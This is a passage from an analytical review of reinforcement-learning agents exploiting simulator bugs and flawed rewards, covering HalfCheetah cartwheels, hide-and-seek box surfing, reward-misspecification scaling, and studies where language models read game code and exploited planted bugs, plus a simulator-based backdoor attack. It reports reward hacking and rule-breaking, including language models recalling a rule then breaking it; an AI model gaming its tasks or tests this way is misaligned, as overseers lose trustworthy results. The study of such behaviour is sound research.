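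The statement is too strong as a law. An agent is unlikely to settle on an error that doesn't raise its score, and it may never reach one that does. For example, Gymnasium's lighter-than-air block was discovered through a software update, not through an agent's strange behaviour.

### The cheetah that learned to cartwheel

The best-measured case comes from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, in which Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could choose an agent's settings better than human experts. One of their test tasks was HalfCheetah, a two-legged body in MuJoCo that moves within a vertical plane. Its reward is essentially its forward speed, with no upper limit, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

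Their agent, PETS (short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), learns to predict the simulator and then plans with its predictions:

1. In the first episode it acts at random and records what happens.
2. It trains several neural networks on all the recordings so far, to predict the next state from the present state and an action.
3. At each step of the next episode, a planner draws about 500 candidate sequences of actions, typically 30 steps long, and uses the networks to estimate the return of each.
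4. The planner keeps the best tenth, draws new candidates that resemble them, and repeats this about five times. The agent then takes the first action of the resulting plan and plans again.
5. After the episode it adds the new recordings to the old ones and returns to the second step, for 300 episodes in all.

The policy here is the networks and planner together. The planner may act on a mistaken prediction, but the cheetah's high returns were computed by MuJoCo. A gait that works only in the predictions earns nothing there, and the next round of training corrects the mistake. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) suggests what happens without that correction. Its policies almost never fell inside a learned simulator, then fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional one.

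Zhang and colleagues divided the settings into two groups, three for training the networks and five for the planner. They tuned each group separately, with four methods:

- Random search tries 40 random combinations of settings for the full 300 episodes each.
- Hyperband starts many random combinations, drops the poor ones early and continues with the best.
- Population-based training runs 40 agents side by side. Every five episodes it replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, and changes the settings of the copies.
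- A backtracking variant does the same, but also stores the best agents from earlier in training and periodically brings them back to replace poor performers.

The tuned cheetah agents earned about ten times the return of agents using settings that an expert had chosen by hand. On the one-legged Hopper, the gain was only 1.5 to 2 times. The cheetah gained more because of an unplanned gait, in which it throws itself over and cartwheels continually, going much faster than it can run. When population-based training tuned the network settings, the top five agents averaged around 50,000 points per episode, or 50 per step. In the standard version of the task, the reward is roughly the speed in metres per second, so this would be about 180 kilometres an hour. Some agents became so fast that the simulation stopped with a numerical overflow, an error that occurs when a calculation produces a number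 too large to handle.

#### Why one tuning method missed the gait

In the runs that tuned the planner, the backtracking variant never produced a cartwheel. All its agents learned to run fast, and most ended at around 10,000 points. According to Zhang and colleagues, a cheetah has to fall over before it can roll, and an agent that starts falling over scores badly for a while. The backtracking step, which was meant to prevent drops in performance, replaced such agents with earlier ones that ran well, which kept them from learning the roll that scores much higher.

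The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, because most agents from random search, which has no backtracking, also finished near 10,000 in those runs. The result was probably different with the network settings. The chart for those runs compares four methods and marks the simulation as broken four times, which suggests that the backtracking variant broke it as well. Backtracking therefore seems to have made the gait harder to find under some settings, but not impossible.

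An agent that takes over another's networks and settings normally also gets the recordings of its experience. When Zhang and colleagues left the recordings out, performance on HalfCheetah fell by 75% in the network-tuning runs and by 25% in the planner-tuning runs. This is probably because networks must be trained on cartwheels to predict them, and recordings of ordinary running contain none. In a separate test of 40 agents, those that planned only a few steps ahead did well in the first ten episodes but never learned the faster gaits.

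The result is more repeatable than the million points in Q*bert. Zhang and colleagues trained new agents with the best settings from each method, using five random seeds. The changing schedules from population-based training did not carry over well to new runs. The fixed settings from random search and Hyperband did better, and the simulation overflowed again in some of these evaluations.

#### The gait and the overflow

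The cartwheel is a separate matter from the overflow. The task rewards forward speed and doesn't require the cheetah to stay upright. Rolling is a physically sensible way to move, and it suits a body that can't tip sideways or get hurt. The gait exploits a missing rule, since a designer who disliked it would add one, such as ending the episode when the cheetah turns over, rather than correct the code.

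The overflow is a fault, because no legal motion should make an engine produce a number it can't handle. It is unlikely to have come from just a slightly faster cartwheel, since a speed of 50 metres per second is far below that limit. Some quantity must have grown explosively from one step to the next, as the energy of the spring does. The overflow also didn't benefit the agent, since it stopped the run.

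The study leaves open how much of the speed before the crash was genuine. Contact errors would be largest when a body strikes the ground many times a second at high speed, and each strike might have added some energy. Replaying the same actions with a time step half as long would be a good test. If the cheetah still reached the same speed, the simulated physics allows it. If it slowed down considerably, numerical error accounted for part of its original speed. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of rerun to diagnose their flying can, changing one setting at a time while keeping the recorded actions fixed.

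Zhang and colleagues also give two explanations for the overflow. One caption attributes it to a bug in MuJoCo, and another to a bug in the HalfCheetah environment that lets the forward speed grow to infinity. An engine bug could affect any robot simulated in MuJoCo, whereas a badly chosen joint strength or body weight in the task's own files would affect only this cheetah.

### Jittering feet, gliding hips and a flying humanoid

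The case in *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) is better diagnosed but has less data. The paper presents a small four-legged robot and a matching simulation in MuJoCo. In early experiments, some policies earned high rewards by jittering the simulated robot's feet very quickly, which pushed it forward. The real robot did not move forward when it made the same motions.

To find out why, Lupu and colleagues sent rapid commands to the simulated motors without using a learned policy, and watched whether the robot slid along the floor. They then adjusted the two MuJoCo settings that control how soft and how damped contacts are, until the sliding stopped. This is good evidence that the contact model was at fault, though it may not have been the only cause. The motor controller was also responding too strongly to small errors, which made the movements jerky, so they slowed the response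 of the simulated motors. They mention the early experiments only in passing and don't say how many policies behaved this way.

MuJoCo's contact calculations also let agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek push ramps out through the walls. But an odd gait does not always mean the physics is faulty. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by Batra and colleagues, who wanted a simulated humanoid to discover as many ways of moving as possible. Their algorithm sorted gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They expected a share near zero for both feet to be impossible, but they had also removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over and learned to glide on its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and both feet off the ground nearly all the time.

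Dharna and colleagues count this movement among exploits of bugs in a hand-written physics engine. Their own description doesn't support that, because a person can scoot across a floor in much the same way. The researchers had deliberately removed a rule that prevented the agent from moving like this.

In 2021, tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, reported on a forum that an agent had learned to fly in a humanoid task built on PyBullet, the Python interface to the Bullet physics engine. A missing rule can explain a cartwheel or a glide, but if this report is accurate, the simulation itself must have been at fault. A robot's motors act only between its own parts, so once it has left the ground, with no air to push against, moving its joints cannot keep it climbing.

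The thread is weak evidence because it links to a video but gives no code, settings, scores or number of runs. The agent was also "curiosity-driven", which normally means it earned a bonus for reaching situations it could not yet predict. Flying would have been new to it, so the bonus, rather than the reward for walking, may have led it to fly.

Two other users described the same problem. One was training a four-legged robot to jump and found that it had learned to fly. The other had a robot that shot into the air whenever it started to fall over, but didn't mention any learning. That second report resembles the can in the basket, since the fault occurs even when nothing is searching for it. Erwin Coumans, the forum's administrator, replied that his team had also trained the humanoid and that it could have issues if users weren't careful. He listed joints hitting their limits, excessive forces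 and overly long time steps as possible causes, and suggested smaller torques and shorter steps. Nobody in the thread reported whether this helped.

### Grinding along the wall in Gran Turismo Sport

Racing games also contain physics simulators. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained agents to drive a lap as fast as possible in a PlayStation game known for its realistic handling. Lap time is a poor reward for training because it arrives only at the end of the lap and gives little information about which steering actions were good. The researchers instead rewarded progress, measured as the distance gained along the centre line of the track since the previous step.

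With that reward alone, the agents never braked. In sharp curves they scraped along the wall, which turned the car. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to the discounting of future rewards. During training, the agent issued ten commands a second with a discount factor of about 0.98, so progress five seconds ahead counted for only about 36% of its full value. Braking slows the car at first but lets it leave the curve faster, so an agent that undervalues later progress will brake too little.

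Their first remedy was a fixed penalty for touching a wall. A small one had no effect, and with a large one the agent braked fully and stood still, where it couldn't hit anything. A fixed penalty charges the same for a brush at low speed as for a crash at full speed, so it gives an agent that is going to touch the wall anyway no reason to slow down first. The version that worked grows with the car's energy of motion:

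r = progress − c‖v‖² while the car is touching a wall, and r = progress otherwise

Here v is the car's velocity and c = 0.0005. Halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter, so braking lowers the penalty even when it doesn't prevent contact. The resulting agents learned to slow down about 100 metres before a hairpin. In one setting, their best lap took 1 minute 15.913 seconds, 0.15 seconds faster than the best of more than 50,000 human players.

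Fuchs and colleagues don't call the wall-riding a simulator bug, and they couldn't have checked, because the game gave them no access to its car dynamics. The game slows a car that hits a wall by an amount that depends on the car's energy. If that slowdown is realistic enough, wall-riding is a poor strategy that only a short-sighted agent would choose, and the right fix is a penalty in the reward, which they used. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same penalty but describes it as preventing a more efficient strategy that saves time by hitting a wall. If so, the game is too lenient with cars that scrape along its walls, and even an agent that fully valued future rewards would do it. Comparing lap times with and without wall-riding would show which explanation is right.

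## Box surfing and other exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, two teams of agents play against each other, so an exploit that helps one team hurts the other. The agents in Gran Turismo Sport drove alone against the clock, so scraping along a wall hurt no opponent. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe the hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. An autocurriculum is a series of problems that players set for each other, since each successful strategy gives the opponents a new problem to solve. The researchers tracked training over hundreds of millions of games, so they could report roughly when an exploit appeared and how the other team responded.

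### The rules and the training

The game takes place in a square arena, simulated in MuJoCo, with boxes, ramps and walls. Each team has one to three agents. According to the technology site Packt Hub, an agent moves by applying a horizontal force to itself, and it can also turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40% of them (96 steps) the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if no seeker sees any of them and −1 if a seeker sees at least one. The seekers receive the opposite. If the seekers have a hider in view for k steps, the returns are:

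hiders: 144 − 2k

seekers: 2k − 144

The hiders' and seekers' rewards add up to zero, apart from a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Boxes and ramps don't appear in the reward, so a fort or a ramp helps an agent only by changing who sees whom. No return can exceed 144, so an agent with an exploit scores no higher than a very good player without one. In Q*bert, by contrast, researchers could tell at once from the million points that something odd had happened.

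The agents learned by self-play, competing against copies of themselves. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained their policy, the network that chooses actions, on batches of recorded play. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted and less likely if it turned out worse, and it limits how far each update can change the policy. During training, the critic can use the positions of objects that the agent can't see, but the policy can use only the agent's own view.

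Baker and colleagues ran this training three times independently. Bowen Baker told the news site Inverse that about 4,000 games ran in parallel and that the whole process took five days. To complete nearly 500 million games in that time, each parallel simulation must have finished a game about every three and a half seconds.

### Six stages

The agents passed through six stages. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the count for the last stage, and the researchers' account gives the others.

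| Total episodes | Team | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build forts from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers | Bring a ramp to the fort and climb over |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers | Ride boxes to the fort ("box surfing") |
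| 458 million | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

The agents began box surfing 270 million episodes after reaching the fourth stage, more than twice as long as it had taken them to get that far. Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages didn't surprise the researchers, who suspected after the fourth that the agents had run out of new strategies. If they had stopped there, they would have published the environment without seeing its best-known exploit. Other environments that look safe after limited training may also have exploits that agents haven't yet found. OpenAI also found that agents trained with small batches, which base each update on less experience, never reached the fourth stage in the episodes allotted.

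Part of the reason for the wait is that surfing takes several actions in sequence, and the early ones bring no reward by themselves. Suppose it takes five actions, and a seeker happens to do each one in one game out of twenty. If the actions are independent, the whole sequence occurs by accident about once in 3.2 million games. A small experiment would probably miss it, but in 270 million games it would happen more than 80 times, giving the training algorithm something to reinforce. The numbers are made up, but they show how the scale of training can determine whether an exploit appears.

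The reward curve alone wouldn't have identified surfing, because the hiders' reward falls whenever seekers find a new strategy, whether it uses a ramp cleverly or exploits a software fault. OpenAI warns that in games like this, reward can't even show reliably whether agents are improving or have stagnated. Other measurements help a little. *AutoDIME* (2022), which tested a training method on a simpler version of the game, recognised the ramp stage by an increase in how far the ramps moved. But an increase in box movement could mean surfing or just a lot of building, so somebody still has to watch the games.

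Three runs are better evidence than one, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often training leads to box surfing. Even if surfing appeared in all three, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would extend from 29% to 100%. OpenAI describes "as many as six" strategies.

### How an agent rides a box

Surfing makes use of the ramps that the hiders have locked:

1. A seeker drags an unlocked box to the edge of the arena and leaves it beside a locked ramp. The seeker can't move the ramp, but it can still climb it.
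2. It climbs the ramp and steps onto the box, which is too high to climb from the floor.
3. It grabs the box it is standing on, so that the box has to move with it.
4. It moves. The environment applies a horizontal force to the seeker without checking whether it is on the ground, and the box comes along.
5. It steers the box to the hiders' fort, where it can look over the walls or jump in.

A real person standing on a crate couldn't do this. Let the seeker have mass m and the box mass M, and let both accelerate at rate a. The move action applies a force F to the seeker, the grip passes a pull P on to the box, and the floor resists with friction f. Then:

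ma = F − P

Ma = P − f

Adding the two equations cancels the pull and leaves (m + M)a = F − f, so the pair speeds up whenever the force F is greater than the friction f. A person standing on a crate can push themselves forward only by pushing the crate backwards just as hard with their feet. That adds −F to the second equation, so the sum has no forward force.

Box surfing works because the action rule moves the seeker with a force from outside the simulated world. This force is a convenient substitute for walking on the floor, but it also lets a seeker on top of a box move the box along with itself. The box moves even if MuJoCo calculates everything correctly, whereas some of Sims's creatures were reportedly helped by a momentum bug.

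### Whether surfing is a bug

Writers disagree about which part of the software made surfing possible. Dharna and colleagues describe it as a bug in the physics simulator, but the OpenAI explanation they quote attributes it to the agents' "actuation mechanism", the rule that turns an action into a force. They inserted "in MuJoCo" in brackets, although OpenAI's researchers chose that rule when they designed the game. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), a republished TechCrunch report, more accurately calls surfing an unintended feature of the game world.

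To prevent surfing, the researchers could have applied the movement force only while an agent touches the floor, or stopped agents from grabbing what they stand on. Either change would be a bug fix if they had meant the move action to represent walking, and a new rule if they had meant it as a general push. They probably hadn't considered which they meant, since, according to Quanta Magazine, they never prohibited climbing on boxes and didn't foresee that an agent could move a box while on top of it.

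The code worked as written, so surfing is more like the Tennis player who never serves than the blinking pyramid in Q*bert. Unlike refusing to serve, though, riding a box this way is physically impossible. Surfing is best described as a missing condition in the action rule that has the effect of a physics bug. A more accurate physics engine would still reproduce it as long as the action rule stayed the same.

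The reward was correct throughout. A seeker that rode up to a fort and looked inside really did have a hider in view.

### Running away, losing the ramps and jumping off them

OpenAI writes in its post about the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Packt Hub reproduces the post's list of surprising behaviours, which contains surfing and three other exploits that involve different parts of the software.

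In rare cases, before the game had a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Dharna and colleagues, whose account draws partly on the recollection of their co-author Jeff Clune, add that early versions had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added outer walls and the penalty. The exploit required nothing physically impossible. Running away is a good way to hide, and the designers had not yet written a rule to keep the agents in the arena.

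Dharna and colleagues also write that the hiders always won this way, whereas according to the post, the behaviour was rare. Both can be true if the hiders seldom discovered the trick during training but it always worked when they did.

The second exploit did depend on the physics engine. The simulator prevented agents from walking through walls, according to Quanta Magazine. But hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall. MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so a hard enough push could plausibly carry a ramp out the far side.

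In the third, seekers found that if they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they could launch themselves upward. OpenAI's caption gives no cause, and it is less clear that anything went wrong. Ordinary ramps also turn forward motion into height. Suppose a seeker of mass m reaches the ramp at speed v and keeps pushing with force F over a distance d. With gravity g, the highest it can rise without help from other moving bodies is:

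h = (½mv² + Fd) / (mg)

A jump higher than this would mean that the engine's contact calculation had added energy, as it did to the flying can in Zhou and colleagues' tests, while a lower jump would be unusual play within the simulated physics. Without measurements, the launch can only be attributed to the physics engine provisionally, and with less confidence than the vanishing ramps.

Agents can find surprising strategies without exploiting faulty software. In a variant of the game where Baker and colleagues gave the hiders food to protect, the hiders learned to trap the seekers during the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move. The rules allowed this, and the physics was ordinary. A designer who wanted to prevent it would have to add a rule protecting the seekers.

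### Varied arenas

Researchers often vary an environment from one episode to the next so that agents can't memorize it. This might also prevent exploits, because an exploit that depends on exact circumstances stops working when they change. The pyramid glitch in Q*bert, for example, usually failed if there was a short delay at the start of the game.

Baker and colleagues compared versions of hide-and-seek with different amounts of randomization. Surfing appeared in the most varied version, which had random rooms and objects and where the agents went through all six stages. Without walls, they went through only two to four stages and never got as far as surfing.

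Later work with the game's "quadrant" version, in which the arena has one room in a corner, fits this pattern. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes four stages, ending with the hiders' defence against ramps. *AutoDIME*, which used a "teacher" program to choose where the ramp and boxes start, also reports a progression through four phases in a single training run.

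The likely reason is that surfing doesn't depend on the arena's layout. The move action works in every arena whether or not the agent is on the floor, so a seeker that has learned to surf can do it wherever it finds a loose box and a ramp. Varied arenas also reward agents for learning to handle objects in general, a skill surfing needs. In an unchanging arena, a fixed routine may be enough, so the agents may never develop that skill.

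The comparison has a weakness, though, because simpler versions can also lack the materials for surfing. The 2023 quadrant experiments had a single box, which the hiders locked across the doorway, leaving the seekers nothing to ride. The ablation also counts stages rather than exploits, so it doesn't establish that variety produces more exploits overall, only that variety didn't prevent this one.

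Varying the simulation between episodes would discourage box surfing only if it changed the faulty rule itself, for example by making the move action fail off the ground in some episodes. Varying masses and friction, as robotics researchers do to prepare policies for real machines, would make some boxes harder to ride, but the move action would still work off the ground.

### Opponents as a source of exploits and of defences

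The surfing bug was in the game from the first episode, but the seekers had little reason to use it while they could still move a ramp directly to the fort. The exploit became worth learning once the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the arena, where the easiest remaining use for a ramp was to climb onto a box.

An agent playing alone may settle on an ordinary strategy that scores well and never find a bug. An opponent may counter that strategy, forcing the agent to find another. OpenAI compared hide-and-seek with training that had no opponents and rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited. The agents trained without opponents moved objects around with no apparent aim. This supports the idea that competition drove the purposeful use of boxes and ramps, but the comparison didn't test whether agents without opponents would exploit fewer bugs.

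Competition also led the hiders to learn a defence. Their team loses a point for every step in which a surfing seeker sees a hider, so their training favours anything that stops this. About 78 million episodes after surfing appeared, they had learned to lock every box before building their shelter. In Q*bert, no opponent lost points when the agent exploited the glitch, so nothing in training discouraged the exploit.

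The hiders' defence countered box surfing but did not remove the bug behind it. At the end of training, the move action still worked whether or not an agent was on the floor, so seekers could surf again if hiders left even one box unlocked. Baker and colleagues note that the defence was incomplete. Hiders also had to carry it out during the 96 steps of preparation, when they were already short of time. The World Economic Forum article describes one hider building the fort while another dealt with the ramps.

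Because the protection is part of the hiders' learned policy, new hiders would have to learn it again. Further training could also weaken the habit in existing hiders if every seeker stopped surfing, since locking spare boxes would no longer increase their reward. Nobody reported this happening here, but the possibility is a reason to fix a known fault in the code rather than rely on opponents to stop agents from exploiting it.

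Opponents can't counter some exploits. A seeker that starts 96 steps late can't catch a hider that runs forever behind a wall, and it can't bring back a ramp that has left the arena. The researchers had to deal with the running themselves. Reliable ramp removal would probably have prevented box surfing too, since seekers need a ramp to get onto a box. Seekers did surf in the published runs, so the hiders can't have been removing the ramps consistently.

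Locking the boxes was the last stage anyone reported, and the World Economic Forum article suggests that no new strategies were left in this game after it. But the researchers had thought much the same after the fourth stage, and box surfing appeared 270 million episodes later.

Agents that start with some knowledge of the world get through the early stages much faster. *AgentGarten* (2026) replayed the game with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model. After each round of five games, the agents wrote notes for the next round. The hiders built a shelter by round 4, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within about 50 games. *AgentGarten* mentions no surfing, but this is weak evidence that such agents would avoid it. They played few games and moved by submitting short programs, and the hider prepared the scene before handing over to the seeker. Knowing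 how real ramps work helps an agent use one, but gives it no reason to expect that it can move a box while standing on it. However, a model might have read about OpenAI's experiment.

### Tool use or exploit

Baker and colleagues present surfing as the fifth stage of emergent tool use, alongside forts and ramps. But OpenAI also lists it as a surprising behaviour, next to ramps that vanish through walls, and in a Twitter announcement quoted by The Sociable, it described the agents as using tools "to break our simulated physics". OpenAI writes that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected surfing to happen and that "it was exciting when it did".

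Whether to call this creativity is partly a matter of interpretation, but surfing, the most surprising strategy in the experiment, was also the one that depended most on rules unlike those of the real world. It therefore fits badly with the researchers' view, reported by Quanta Magazine, that the unexpected behaviours prove their system can discover new tasks in a setting with real-world rules. Danny Lange of the game company Unity said that the agents' behaviour replicates what one sees in a living being. People do build shelters and climb ramps, but no animal can propel a box by standing on it and holding on.

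The researchers removed endless running, which ended the contest, but kept box surfing, which gave the hiders a new problem to solve. That was a sensible choice for a study of how strategies build on each other. The six stages therefore describe play in an environment that had been partly repaired, and the published accounts don't include a count of the other exploits the team found and fixed.

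## Experiments that vary the agent, the noise or the bugs

The hide-and-seek experiment can't show whether a smaller network would have discovered box surfing later or not at all. Most case reports have this problem because they have no comparison group. The tuning comparison on HalfCheetah and the simpler versions of hide-and-seek come closest to providing one, but neither was designed to measure exploits. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprises that turned up during research on something else, and mostly left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour. In other experiments, researchers plan the comparison in advance. Some give different agents the same flawed task, some add noise to the controls, and others put bugs into a game and count how many an agent finds.

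### Larger networks and finer controls

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agent. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and flying the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward, representing what the designer wants, and one or more flawed versions of it, nine across the four tasks. They trained agents on a flawed reward and measured the effect on the true reward.

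The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. Overall, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. For four of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size.

One of these sudden drops came in a traffic task where cars join a main road from a ramp. The true goal was a short average commute, but the flawed reward favoured a high average speed. Self-driving cars controlled by small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic a little, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and left their passengers stuck. With 18 cars on the main road and two on the ramp, the average speed would be 20 metres per second if the two merged and all 20 cars drove at that speed. If the two stood still and the other 18 drove at 25, the average would be 22.5.

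Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one task:

- **Training time (Riverraid).** The flawed reward penalized jerky flying too lightly. The true reward rose with it at first, then fell as training went on.
- **Precision of the controls (traffic).** They rounded the agent's commands to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one.
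- **Quality of information (COVID).** More testing in the population gave the agent a better picture of the outbreak. The flawed reward again stayed about the same, and the true one fell slightly.

In the last two cases, the more capable agents gained nothing from the flaw. They settled on different policies that scored equally well under the flawed reward, which did not favor the one people would have wanted. Greater capability was not always harmful. In another version of Riverraid, the flawed reward was for staying alive without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more.

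Sudden drops are a problem for anyone who tests a small agent and extrapolates to a larger one. Pan and colleagues tried to catch bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had approved. They tested three detectors on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The best result was 89%, on one traffic task, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

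All nine flaws were in the reward, not the simulator, so the results apply to software bugs only by analogy. A flaw in a reward formula usually affects the agent everywhere, and a more skilful agent can exploit it more. But a software bug may affect only a tiny part of a game, and a large network that plays well could never find it. The analogy is probably better for physics engines, which make small errors at every step, than for the blinking pyramid in Q*bert.

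Pan and colleagues did find one apparent simulator bug. In the version of Riverraid that rewarded survival, some agents got the plane to halt at the start of a level while the game kept running, and so earned a high reward for staying alive without shooting. Pan and colleagues call this a bug in the simulator, though a game that waits for the player's first move would look much the same. They don't report how many agents did this or the size of their networks, so the one exploit that bears directly on simulator bugs is also just a case report.

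### Bugs planted in the rules

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted bugs in the games themselves and left the reward function as it was. Five text games received one bug each:

- Tower of Hanoi accepts a larger disk on top of a smaller one.
- The 15-puzzle lets the player swap any two neighbouring tiles.
- Wordle accepts a guess that is too short and fills in the missing letters correctly.
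- Minesweeper shows where the mines are if the player uncovers the same square twice.
- Sudoku accepts zeros and ignores them when it checks for a win.

The first four bugs change which moves are possible or what the player can see. The Sudoku bug is in the check for winning, so it is closer to a fault in the reward.

The players were 12 language models that could browse a small set of files, including the game's source code. They could therefore find the bug by reading the code, whereas the agents in Q*bert and hide-and-seek had only trial and error. Each model played each game in five sets of three, and a program counted a set if the model exploited the bug at least once. Exploit rates ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, with an average of 34.8%. With about 25 sets per model, the 95% confidence interval around a typical rate of 36% runs from 18% to 57%. That range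 includes every model except Gemini, so the ranking of the others is unreliable.

In a related test, Roth and colleagues hid the solution to a game in one of the files. The models opened that file in only 12.7% of sets on average. Three models never opened it but exploited the planted bugs in 28% to 40% of sets. Accidental exploits may explain part of the difference, since a weak player sometimes breaks the rules by mistake, such as by putting a large disk on a small one, and the buggy game accepts the move. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, but also show reasoning in which models recall the rule and then break it. Counting how often the same models try illegal moves in the unmodified games would help estimate how many exploits were mistakes.

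They also made three of the games harder, with more disks, more shuffling or fewer guesses, and ran five of the models on them. Most of the models exploited the flaws more often as the difficulty rose. Both the bug and the hidden solution were available, so the increase isn't specific to bugs. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate, but not to zero.

Greater skill can have two opposing effects, which may reconcile this result with that of Pan and colleagues, whose stronger agents often did more harm to the true reward. A more skilled agent is better at finding and carrying out an exploit, but it also gets more reward from playing normally. The Road Runner trick, for example, was useful only to weak players. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much reward the exploit gives. An agent that already wins has little use for a bug that only helps it win, but it would still gain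 from one that gives a hundred times the normal score.

A program that watches for planted bugs misses all the others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which applies the same idea to command-line tasks, therefore treats its rates as lower bounds. Roth and colleagues add that their method assumes an environment has no bugs before any are planted, which rules out most of the older Atari games and physics tasks.

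Someone can also steer an agent towards behaviour of their choosing by changing the simulator's rules. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) altered a simulator's dynamics without changing or seeing the rewards, and agents trained in it learned to take a particular action whenever they observed a hidden trigger.

### Which exploits noise removes

Unlike a person, an agent can play an Atari game twice with exactly the same timing. In an emulator, the outcome will normally be identical, because the game starts in the same state and has no randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) showed how a program called the Brute can exploit this. The Brute keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and the score each one earned. One attempt is enough to learn a sequence's value, since the same sequence will always earn the same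 score. The Brute replays the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at frame t, the game receives

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action that the game received one frame earlier. They recommend ς = 0.25. The table compares the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), a learning agent that looks at the screen and estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It shows average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

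| Game | Brute, exact controls | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, exact controls | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score barely changed. This is good evidence that sticky actions defeat memorization. It doesn't show that they prevent agents from exploiting bugs, because an agent might reach a bug by reacting to what is on the screen.

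Under sticky actions, an exploit's chance of success depends heavily on how much timing error it tolerates. Sticky actions don't affect holding the joystick in one direction, because repeating the previous action changes nothing. Only a change of direction can arrive late, and it arrives at most k frames late with probability 1 − 0.25^(k+1). Suppose an exploit needs ten changes of direction. If each has to land on an exact frame, the sequence succeeds with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. If each can be up to two frames late, which is a thirtieth of a second, the probability is about 85%.

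A 5.6% chance of success can be enough to make an exploit worthwhile. If the exploit yields a million points and ordinary play yields 10,000, attempting it has an expected return of about 56,000. Noise would still make the exploit harder to discover, since the right sequence would work only about once in 18 attempts.

Random starting positions, another common safeguard, are weaker. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after the start, so an agent can exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Their example, which they learned of from the researcher Ziyu Wang, is Q*bert. They published it months before the Freiburg group reported the blinking pyramid, and it isn't clear from their account whether it was the same bug. The blinking pyramid exploit still worked in some of the Freiburg group's test episodes despite random starts.

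The Montezuma's Revenge agent lost most of its score under sticky actions, but they should affect the treasure room curse less, because it only requires a push in one direction. Noise in the controls would probably do little to prevent box surfing, because the move action works off the ground even if it arrives a frame late.

Some bugs are unaffected by noise. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) removed the usual time limit and found that games of BattleZone got permanently stuck, which they attribute to an emulator bug. More than 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. One such episode could ruin a whole training run. The researchers discovered the problem by chance and suspect that other games have it too.

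In BattleZone the agent earns nothing while stuck, so the fault is a nuisance rather than an exploit. If the game rewarded staying alive, as Riverraid does, the agent would benefit from the same fault. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest ending an episode after five minutes without reward. This would also stop the Tennis player who never serves, but not the agent at the blinking pyramid, which keeps scoring points. They also recommend replacing the usual time limit with one of 100 hours, which would let a scoring loop like that run for much longer.

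### Agents that look for bugs

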